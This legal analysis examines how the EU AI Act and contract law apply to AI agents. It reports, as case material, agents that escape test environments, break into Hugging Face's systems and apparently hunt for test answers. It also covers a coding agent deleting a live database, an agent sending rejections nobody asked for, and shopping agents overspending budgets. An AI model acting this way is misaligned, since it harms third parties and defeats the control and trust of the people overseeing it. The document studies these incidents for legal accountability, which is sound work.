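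The duties to share information work badly for a company that becomes a provider by putting an ordinary agent to a high-risk use. Article 53 entitles companies that intend to build a model into their own systems to information about it, but this company bought a finished product. Article 25(4) calls for a written agreement with the model's supplier, but probably nobody drew one up because nobody planned a high-risk system. The company may be able to use Article 89, which lets a "downstream provider" (the provider of a system that contains a model) complain about a model provider's breach of the Act, but a complaint does not produce the missing test results in time for the company to keep using the agent lawfully.

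### What standards and guidance can add

Laws often state duties in general terms and leave technical standards and official guidance to make them specific. This has advantages for AI agents, since a standard is easier to revise than a regulation. For example, the risk management standard EN 18228 turns Article 9 into a structured process for identifying, assessing and controlling risks, according to VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026). AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a detailed guideline on human oversight under Article 14. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the deployer's duties in Article 26.

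Most of the standards are still unfinished. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 only the draft on quality management had completed its public consultation. Those on risk management, oversight and cybersecurity were still working drafts. The standards bodies took exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026, but only one standard was out by October. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. Without such a standard, the company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" oversight of an agent means.

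It is also uncertain how well the finished standards will deal with agents. Nannini and colleagues expect them to cover matters such as privileges and autonomous action, but note that recent surveys of attacks on agents came too late for the cybersecurity draft. They cite a think tank, The Future Society, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The reply is plausible, but it depends on documents that mostly do not exist yet, and even excellent standards would leave out agents that are not high-risk.

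### Ordinary coding and shopping agents

Few duties apply to an agent that is not high-risk. The European Commission points to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and to the transparency rules. A provider may need to build in safeguards to comply with the bans. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the 2026 amendment they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. The model provider still has its duties under Article 53 and, for the most capable models, Article 55.

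None of these duties would have kept the agents in the purchase and deletion cases within their limits. The shopping agent overspent without manipulating or deceiving anyone. Even if the other company had trained its engineers well and told everyone they were dealing with an AI system, its coding agent could still have deleted the live database. For coding agents, Nannini and colleagues list only the transparency rules under the AI Act, though the EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act may apply if the code goes into products with digital elements.

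The consumer who bought the phone has no duties under the Act, because she is not a deployer. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, says more broadly in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Act does not affect private use. But the exclusion for private use removes only the user's duties, and the agent's builder and model provider keep theirs. It also covers only a "purely personal non-professional activity" (Article 2(10), quoted by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026), so a freelance photographer who sends the same agent to buy a phone for her business is a deployer.

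### Whether a disobedient agent is still used under its deployer's authority

The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority". In the applicants case, the company could therefore argue that it had no deployer duties when the agent sent rejections that nobody had requested, because the agent was no longer under its authority.

One reason to accept this argument is that authority usually implies permission. A company that has banned an action has not authorised it, and it would be odd to call the action the company's own "use" of the system. The Act's classification of systems also depends heavily on what people intend. A reading that ignored the company's instructions would treat a careful company and a reckless one as the same kind of user.

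On the opposite reading, "authority" means control over the system. A company has authority over an agent because it chose the agent, gave it access and can switch it off, even if it didn't approve every action. The definition supports this reading because it refers to the use of a system and doesn't mention individual acts. Recital 12 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) describes AI systems as having "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The legislature evidently expected systems to do things nobody specifically ordered.

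The second reading is better, mainly because the first would weaken Article 26, which requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. If a company stopped being the deployer whenever its agent disobeyed, these duties would disappear exactly when people needed them. The first reading is more convincing when the company has lost control of the agent. If a thief runs the agent with stolen credentials, for example, the thief is the one using it. Prompt injection is closer to ordinary disobedience because the company is still running the agent and can stop it, so the company probably remains the deployer.

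A company can be using an agent "under its authority", and so be its deployer under the Act, even when the agent exceeds the authority the company delegated to it. A deployer owes Article 26 duties only if the system is high-risk, and an agent exceeding its authority does not by itself prove a breach of those duties. A company that followed the provider's instructions and assigned a competent supervisor may have complied even though the agent exceeded its authority. Deployer status also does not determine whether a contract binds the company or whether the company owes anyone damages.

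### Orders, fines and complaints

When a company breaks the Act, the authority can order it to correct the breach and, in serious cases, can have the system withdrawn from the market. Each member state sets penalties within the limits in Article 99. The ceilings below come from the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
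| Duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, supplier agreements, transparency | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A small company with a turnover of €10 million that fails to supervise a high-risk recruitment agent therefore risks at most €300,000, while a large company with a turnover of €1 billion risks up to €30 million. The lower figure also applies to somewhat larger firms, which the Act calls small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. Model providers face a separate system of fines.

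More than one authority may handle the same incident. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has been the only supervisor for most agents whose builder also made the underlying model. It would supervise Anthropic as the provider of Claude Code, while a national authority would supervise a software company that used it. If the national authority suspects that Anthropic has broken the Act, it can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to decide whether to act. The AI Office can also accept binding commitments from a company, or impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies with its orders.

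Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the authority under Article 85, even if they never used the agent. This includes the rejected applicants and the customers who lost data. But the authority only has to take a complaint into account in its supervisory work and handle it under its usual procedures. Article 85 gives the complainant no right to a particular decision or to compensation.

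Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer makes based on a high-risk system's output. It covers most systems listed in Annex III, including recruitment tools, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. In the applicants case, the company might object that it made no decision, because the agent sent the rejections by itself. Accepting that objection would seem perverse, because applicants would have fewer rights the less a human was involved. The Act also leaves in place EU data protection rules on decisions made solely by automated means. An explanation may help an applicant prove discrimination, but it does not compensate her for the lost chance of a job.

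Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions, in which an approved organisation sues a business on behalf of many consumers. The article has applied since 27 July 2026. The organisation can seek an order to stop the practice, or redress such as compensation. The customer who lost her photos could benefit, but the business customer who lost €200,000 and the outside firm in the break-in case are not consumers.

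The EU directive on representative actions does not supply the missing claim for damages. It lets an organisation bring many consumers' claims together and seek redress, which can include money, but only where other EU or national law already gives each consumer a right to compensation.

### Why the Act gives no claim for damages

The Act's "Remedies" section covers complaints, explanations and protection for whistleblowers. Article 99 mentions damage to victims only as one of the factors an authority may consider when it sets a fine. Under the same article, a company gets credit for steps it took to reduce the harm. An offer to pay the victims might therefore lower the fine, but the article does not require the company to make one. Fines that the AI Office imposes on the providers it supervises go into the EU budget.

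The AI Act has no article giving victims a right to compensation. By contrast, Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, gives that right to anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation. Recital 9 of the AI Act leaves existing rights to compensation in place. Recitals are not binding, but this one is consistent with the Act's articles, which neither create a claim for damages nor remove one that a victim has under contract law, product liability or national negligence law.

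One can still argue that the Act implies a right to compensation. In a 2023 case about Mercedes-Benz, the Court of Justice held that member states had to give car buyers a right to compensation when an unlawful device weakened their cars' emission controls. The approval rules for cars did not mention such a right, but the Court found that they protected individual buyers as well as the public. A job applicant rejected by a badly supervised AI recruitment agent could argue that the Act's high-risk duties likewise protect her, since they aim partly to protect fundamental rights.

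The comparison is imperfect. The Court relied heavily on the certificate of conformity that a manufacturer issues for each car, which assures the buyer that the car meets the rules. A job applicant receives nothing comparable from the maker of an AI system. Recital 9 also suggests that the legislature expected compensation to come from other laws. The Court has not decided whether the argument works for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which do not yet apply. The argument therefore remains open, but a victim would be unwise to rely on it alone.

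A breach may still help a victim who sues under another law, because national courts may treat it as evidence of carelessness. Recital 9 also describes the Act's rules on transparency, documentation and record-keeping as a way to make existing remedies more effective. But the Act gives a private claimant no general right to see the logs or technical documentation, so she has to rely on other rules to obtain them.

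Even an implied right to damages would do little for the two customers in the deletion case. They would first have to show that somebody breached the Act, and its high-risk duties do not apply to an ordinary coding agent. The business customer would still have to claim its €200,000, and the consumer their €3,000, under other law.

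## Agents that break out of tests before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Something similar happens on a smaller scale in the break-in case, where an agent leaves a test and an outside firm pays for the repairs. The AI Act excludes much pre-release testing, and the European Commission and some lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

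### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available and which Fortune (2026) described as the company's most powerful public model. The other was a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. According to the technical report accompanying OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to solve cybersecurity exercises in an isolated environment, with no access to the internet or to the company's other infrastructure. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. It calls the models' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises.

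The agents got into both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI announced its role, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face has since said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and were apparently looking for the answers to the test. The company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. This is the kind of work that costs the firm €400,000 in the break-in case.

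Anthropic had a similar incident this summer. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The reported harm is unauthorised access to their systems.

There have been many smaller incidents. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

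### The argument that the Act does not apply

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Scannell, the William Fry lawyer, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also thinks it is a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

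The argument runs as follows:

1. The Act does not apply to the testing of a model before its release.
2. The models broke into outside systems during tests before their release.
3. Therefore, the Act does not apply to the break-ins.

The first premise is close to the text of Article 2(8), whose exclusion has one exception, for testing "in real world conditions". An accidental escape onto the internet doesn't fall under that exception, even though it puts the agent in real-world conditions, because the Act's definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial. Under that definition, the trial is temporary, takes place outside the laboratory, and tests a system for its intended purpose to gather data and check that the system complies.

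The second premise holds for OpenAI's research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. If OpenAI had also released it in the EU, the July test of that model came after release, so Article 2(8) does not cover it. OpenAI can reply that the research model was responsible for much of the activity. This would make any breach involving GPT-5.6 Sol less serious, but Article 2(8) would still not exclude the test of that model.

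Article 2(6) adds little to the argument, because a company that tests its models to build better products can hardly say that scientific research is its sole purpose. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports the argument better, because it excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The duties of model providers would therefore not apply to the research model.

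### The argument that the Act applies

Bot Mutiny quotes an unnamed Commission official who gave Euronews a simple version of the opposing view. The official said the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews adds that the incident affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

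The comparison is a good reason to have a rule about escapes, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. Under Article 2, whether the Act applies depends on events such as placing a model on the EU market, putting a system into service there or using its output there. Nothing in Article 2(8) ends the exclusion when a test harms somebody.

Article 55, which sets the duties for models with systemic risk, supports a better argument:

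1. A company with such a model on the EU market must comply with Article 55.
2. Article 55 requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's "development", as well as from its release or use.
3. The risk that a model will attack outside companies during a test stems from its development.
4. Therefore, a company that contains its tests badly can breach Article 55.

Defenders of the exclusion can read "development" more narrowly, to cover only choices made during development that cause harm after release, such as training a model on dangerous data. This reading fits a model that never reaches the market, because under a broader one Article 55 would apply to much of what Article 2(8) excludes. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because the exclusion ends once a model is on the market, and the ordinary meaning of "development" includes the further tests that its provider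 runs.

The third premise also requires the risk to be systemic, and access to five customer datasets probably isn't. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks, and a provider can fail to assess a large risk even if the incident that exposes the failure is small. The code of practice for these models lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks that providers must always assess.

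It is harder to say whether the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol were legally separate models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. If the two shared such a run, the Commission could argue that the research model was already on the market in another version. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a court might find it odd to treat a model as released when the company had kept it to itself.

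The better reading is that the Act covers the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, but probably not the testing of a separate model that OpenAI never released. On that reading, two companies could run the same careless test and only the one whose model was already on sale would risk a fine.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

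So far the Office has mostly asked questions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, it asked whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Meta received a request too, according to a report by the news service MLex that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute mentions in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). In November, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

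Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Stanciuc, who relays that report, adds that the Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is essentially the Article 55 argument, and a case built on it would not need the official's theory that an effect on the EU market is enough.

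The dates may be as much of a problem for the Commission as the exclusion. Model providers have had duties under Article 55 since August 2025, but the fines in Article 101 have applied only since 2 August 2026, and the agents broke into Hugging Face in July. EU law does not generally allow an authority to impose a penalty that was not in force at the time of the conduct, so OpenAI could argue that it owes no fine for the break-in itself. The Commission would have a safer case if it could show that the company's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

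### The lawsuits in California

At least three lawsuits rely on the Hugging Face incident. All are in California, under state law, and no plaintiff is seeking compensation for Hugging Face.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes its position that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out three legal grounds:

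- California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing somebody to access it, without permission.
- Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.
- The state's Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue over unlawful business practices if they have suffered an injury themselves. LASST says its staff lost dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident.

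LASST's main obstacle may be the word "knowingly". The Civil Code stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but that does not prove anyone at OpenAI knew of the intrusion while it was happening. According to LASST's complaint, OpenAI took a compromised part of its test environment offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack began three days later. This is good evidence that OpenAI knew of a danger, but it does not show that OpenAI knew of the access itself. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

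LASST is seeking an injunction and its legal fees, but not damages. Its founder said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. Hugging Face seems to be on good terms with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the damage.

In November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), with Irreplaceable Education Fund as first plaintiff, cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. This suit, too, seeks an injunction.

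California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares). It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

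The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of profits, and restitution of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. Such restitution would not obviously help a hacked company. Hugging Face paid its repair costs to its own staff and outside specialists, so OpenAI never obtained that money.

### The break-in case

In the break-in case, the developer may owe no fine. If it built its agent on another company's model, it is not a model provider, so Article 55 does not apply to it. The agent was still in testing, so Article 2(8) exempts the testing from the Act's other duties. The developer risks a fine under Article 55 only if it also provides a model with systemic risk that was already on the EU market and the Commission's reading of "development" prevails.

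Suppose all of this is true, and the AI Office fines the developer €10 million. The fine goes into the EU budget, so the outside firm receives none of it and still has a repair bill of €400,000.

The firm must therefore sue the developer under national law. It has no contract with the developer, so in most cases it will have to prove negligence. If a court in the EU hears the case, the law of the country where the damage occurred will usually apply, even if the developer is American. Criminal law on hacking is unlikely to help much, because the EU's directive on attacks against information systems only requires member states to criminalise intentional access, and the developer did not intend the break-in.

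The research exclusion is no defence to such a claim. It removes duties under the AI Act but does not change national liability law, so a developer with no duties under the Act can still owe the firm €400,000. The exclusion does make the claim harder to prove, because the Act then doesn't require the developer to keep logs of the test or report the escape, and the firm may not know whose agent it was. Hugging Face could not at first tell which model had attacked it, and OpenAI announced its role five days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

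## Whether the user is bound by a purchase the agent was not allowed to make

In the purchase case, a consumer told her shopping agent to spend no more than €500, but it ordered a phone for €780. The shop wants to be paid the €780, and the consumer says she never agreed to that price. Unlike the outside firm in the break-in case, which never had a contract with anyone, the shop has good reason to think it has one because it accepted the agent's order.

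EU law largely leaves this question to national contract law. The E-Commerce Directive requires member states to allow contracts by electronic means, but Hacker and Holweg point out that it has no general rule on who is bound when a fully autonomous system concludes one. The closest precedent in national law is the case of a human representative who spends more than they were authorised to.

### When a human representative oversteps

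Suppose the consumer had sent her nephew. Under section 164 of the German Civil Code, a declaration that a representative makes in the principal's name and within his authority takes effect directly for and against the principal. If the nephew orders a phone for €450 in his aunt's name, she is the buyer and he owes the shop nothing.

If he orders one for €780, he exceeds his actual authority. Under Section 177, the contract then binds her only if she ratifies it, meaning she approves it afterwards. The shop can ask her to decide, and if she doesn't reply within two weeks, the law treats her silence as a refusal.

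Refusing the purchase does not always release the aunt. In *Authority of Agents*, Kleinschmidt (2012) compares European legal systems and finds that all of them protect reasonable reliance on apparent authority. The principal must have created the appearance of authority by her words or conduct, and the other side must reasonably have believed in it. If the aunt has paid without complaint for years whenever her nephew ordered expensive electronics from this shop, the shop can make her pay the €780. German law also requires that she was at fault, for example because she could have noticed what he was doing and stopped him.

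Without ratification or apparent authority, the shop can choose under section 179 either to make the nephew perform the contract himself or to claim damages from him. If he did not know that he lacked authority, he owes only the loss the shop suffered by relying on the contract, such as wasted shipping costs. He owes nothing if the shop knew or should have known that he was over his limit.

French law gives the shop a stronger claim against the principal and a weaker one against the representative. Under Article 1156 of the French Civil Code, an act beyond the representative's powers does not bind the principal unless the other party legitimately believed the representative had those powers. The principal can be bound without being at fault. But Kleinschmidt explains that the representative's liability rests on tort. The shop must therefore prove fault, and it recovers only its reliance loss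 unless the representative expressly guaranteed his authority.

Private limits on some business representatives' authority have no effect on outsiders. Hacker and Holweg give the example of German company law, under which a company cannot rely on internal limits on its managing director's authority to escape a contract the director signed.

If an AI agent makes the purchase instead of the nephew, the shop cannot use section 179 against it, because the agent owns nothing and cannot be sued. The section does not easily apply to the agent's builder either, since the builder never told the shop that it was acting for the consumer. A court could extend section 179 to the builder by analogy, but the builder would then have to guarantee that every user's purchases stay within limits the builder did not set. Releasing the aunt is acceptable because the shop still has a claim against the nephew, but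 if the user of an AI agent is released, the shop will often have no one else to claim from.

### The agent as a tool

One response is that the agent is a tool, like an online order form, rather than a representative, so its output is the user's own declaration.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice took this approach to ordinary automation in 2012. A customer booking flights online had typed "still unknown" as the second passenger's name, and the airline's system automatically confirmed the booking. The court held that declarations made through such a system come from the people or companies using it, and that their meaning depends on how a human recipient would understand them, not on how the computer processes them.

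A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, although the airline's terms did not allow this. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for what it told customers. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, so the case does not show that a chatbot's promise forms a contract. The decision also has no authority in the EU. It concerned a company's chatbot that misled a consumer, and a court might be more reluctant to hold a consumer to what her own agent did.

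A user who has to accept the agent's output as her own can still try to undo it for mistake. Section 119 of the German Civil Code lets a person avoid a declaration if she did not want to make one with that content. Section 120 extends this to declarations that a messenger or device transmits incorrectly. The Federal Court of Justice allowed a computer seller to avoid a sale on this basis in 2005. The seller had priced a notebook at €2,650, a software error listed it on the website at €245, and an automatic email accepted a customer's order at the lower price.

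A party who avoids a contract for mistake must do so without undue delay. Under section 122, she must also compensate the other side's reliance loss, unless the other side knew or should have known of the mistake.

In both the purchase case and the notebook case, one party had settled on a figure and software replaced it with another. But the notebook seller's software garbled the price on its way to the customer, whereas the shopping agent chose a phone, composed an order for €780 and sent exactly that order. A court could therefore say that the mistake lay in how the decision was made. German law calls this a mistake in motive, and the person who made it usually bears the consequences. The notebook case is still the better comparison if the user set a definite limit, because the order contradicts something she had already decided. The comparison is much weaker if she only asked for a good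 phone at a sensible price.

The tool account has more difficulty with rules that depend on what a party knew, as mistake rules often do, because a tool knows nothing. *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case that Gilbert + Tobin describes, concerned trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The courts looked to the programmer's knowledge because the programs were deterministic and did exactly what he had programmed them to do. That reasoning is harder to apply to an AI agent, which nobody programs to pay €780. If the shop also uses an AI agent, and the buyer's agent tells it about the €500 limit, a court will have to decide whether the shop "knew" of the limit even though no employee read the messages.

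Gilbert + Tobin also reports a stricter theory from a scholar named Oliver, who argues that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts makes an open offer to contract on whatever terms the program offers. Courts then don't have to ask what the software intended. The theory works reasonably well when the shop can see only the agent's order. But once the agent has mentioned a limit, the user's conduct communicates a much narrower offer, and the theory no longer explains why she should pay €780.

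### The agent as a representative

The other account applies the rules on representation to the agent, at least by analogy, so a limit on its authority can protect the user. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, calls agency law the orthodox answer in Europe. In her view, the user is bound only if the agent acted within its actual or apparent authority. Otherwise, the dispute shifts to the company that supplied the tool. "Orthodox" seems too strong, since she also describes the agent as a technical means of expressing somebody's will, which is the tool account. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz, quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, proposes a compromise that treats algorithms as "constructive agents" in contract law without making them legal persons.

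The obvious objection is that a representative has to be a person. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot legally be agents at common law. German law lets a minor act as a representative, but a minor is still a person. Kolt also cites Simon Chesterman, who argues that agency law stops being useful where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond actual or apparent authority. This objection is more serious because the shop has no claim against the AI agent under section 179, so if the user is not bound either, the shop has no debtor.

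The shop may also not know that it is dealing with a representative, because an agent that shops through the consumer's own account looks exactly like the consumer. In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a man who had offered catering equipment for sale through his partner's eBay account without her knowledge. The court applied the rules on representation by analogy and held that she was not bound, because she had neither authorised nor tolerated the sale, and careless storage of her password was not enough to create apparent authority. The user of a shopping agent is in a weaker position than the eBay account holder, because the user gave the agent access to the account so that it could buy things.

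The representative account can also leave the user bound. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a company that authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent is negotiating, the company notices that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, then closes a deal above the new limit. According to Kleinschmidt, authority that has ended generally continues to protect an outsider who neither knew nor ought to have known that it ended. If the same rule applies to authority that has been reduced, the company has to honour the deal.

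### What the model rules would change

Legislatures could answer the question directly. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a state enacts it (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

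The guide calls automated systems tools with no independent will, which is close to the tool account, but adds that Article 7 is not meant to displace agency law. Under the guide, attributing the €780 order to the consumer means only that the order is hers rather than the software's, and she can still invoke the rules on mistake.

Article 8, which states may leave out, contains an exception. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions are met:

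1. The party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The second condition makes the exception narrow. The exception would help an owner whose agent offered a new car for one dollar, because any buyer would see that something had gone wrong. But a shop cannot see a buyer's secret spending limit, so the exception would not help a buyer whose agent exceeded it.

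The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, adopted non-binding model rules for consumer contracts on 15 April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). Its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the two most relevant provisions. Article 6 requires the supplier of a digital assistant to let the consumer confirm or object to the assistant's decisions, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions can be attributed to the consumer if the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations.

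At that webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether this was fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably, and whether the institute's "tool" approach differed from agency theory. Both points seem right. If the consumer's reasonable expectations are enough to release her, a shop can lose a sale because of a limit it could not have discovered. The same can happen when a human representative exceeds their authority, but then the shop can sue the representative. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the rules for adding legal certainty but warned that some might impose overly rigid obligations.

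Companies can settle this question by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not adopted, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". It can be an action outside the limits in the parties' contract, one the parties could not reasonably expect, or one that deviates from the settings of the party using the system. The parties can then agree that such an outcome binds nobody, or that a party is released only if it gives prompt notice. Under the third definition, a buyer could reject an order over its own limit even if the seller never knew of the limit. A seller would be unwise to accept that definition without a short deadline for objecting.

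### How often agents break a budget

Whether a user "could reasonably have expected" an overspend depends partly on how common overspending is. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate the prices of 50 products drawn from electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer was told to accept a deal only if it was within budget and otherwise to reject it. Each product was tested with five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's wholesale cost.

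Buyer agents accepted deals over budget at rates ranging from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The other seven models fell between 0.53% and 6.25%. No agent exceeded its budget when the budget was at or above the retail price, so the risk arose when a user asked for something that normally costs more than they would pay, as the consumer who wanted a phone for €500 may have done.

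Gilbert + Tobin appears to be describing this experiment when it reports that agents buying a mobile phone exceeded the user's maximum 10% of the time, and closer to 20% with a mid-range budget. The paper's overall rates support the 10% figure only for the weakest model, and the agents negotiated in a simulation.

These models are now old, and the best current ones do much better. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and small sums of real digital currency. In the tasks about staying within a budget, 304 of 324 runs succeeded. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 made no payment or budget errors in any of the 80 tasks. The other models failed mostly by paying twice for the same data or paying more than the listed price. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests for a second payment, while Claude Sonnet 5.5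 paid all nine. Each model ran each task only once, and the benchmark comes from a company that operates the gateway the models ran through.

Ordinary shopping may be harder for agents. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 tasks that involved filling a basket and using coupons. 85% of the answers respected a spending cap. When the user asked for a basket costing "around" a certain amount, only 49% landed in the requested range, and the agents often spent too little.

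A user of one of the best models can therefore argue fairly convincingly that she did not expect it to ignore a clear limit. The argument is weaker for a cheap model known to overspend, so the exception protects users least when their agents are least reliable. A court could reduce this problem by asking whether she should have expected the particular order the agent placed, since the UNCITRAL guide ties the test to the particular action and its circumstances. The general knowledge that agents sometimes fail would then not count heavily against her.

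### The purchase case

If the agent is treated as a tool, the consumer has bought a phone for €780. Under German law, she can probably avoid the contract for mistake because she had set a definite limit, but she must act quickly and pay the shop's wasted costs.

If the agent is treated as the user's representative, she is not bound by the purchase unless she ratifies it or the shop can show apparent authority. The shop can argue that she deliberately gave the agent her account and card. But German courts usually look for conduct that was repeated or lasted some time, so a single order is weak evidence of apparent authority there. If the shop cannot show apparent authority, it bears its own costs unless it can show that she carelessly set up or instructed the agent.

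The model rules also lead to different results. She remains bound under UNCITRAL's Article 8, because €780 was the shop's ordinary price and nothing about the order looked odd. She probably is not bound under the European Law Institute's Article 22, because a consumer can reasonably expect an assistant to obey a spending cap.

The result changes if the agent told the shop about the limit. This is quite likely, because many of the buyer agents in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues revealed their budgets despite instructions to keep them private unless necessary. Revealing a high budget often led to a worse price, but the disclosure could help the user in court if the order exceeded the budget. A shop that read "my budget is €500" and then accepted an order for €780 could hardly claim to have relied on apparent authority. It would also lose its compensation under section 122 and its protection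 under Article 8.

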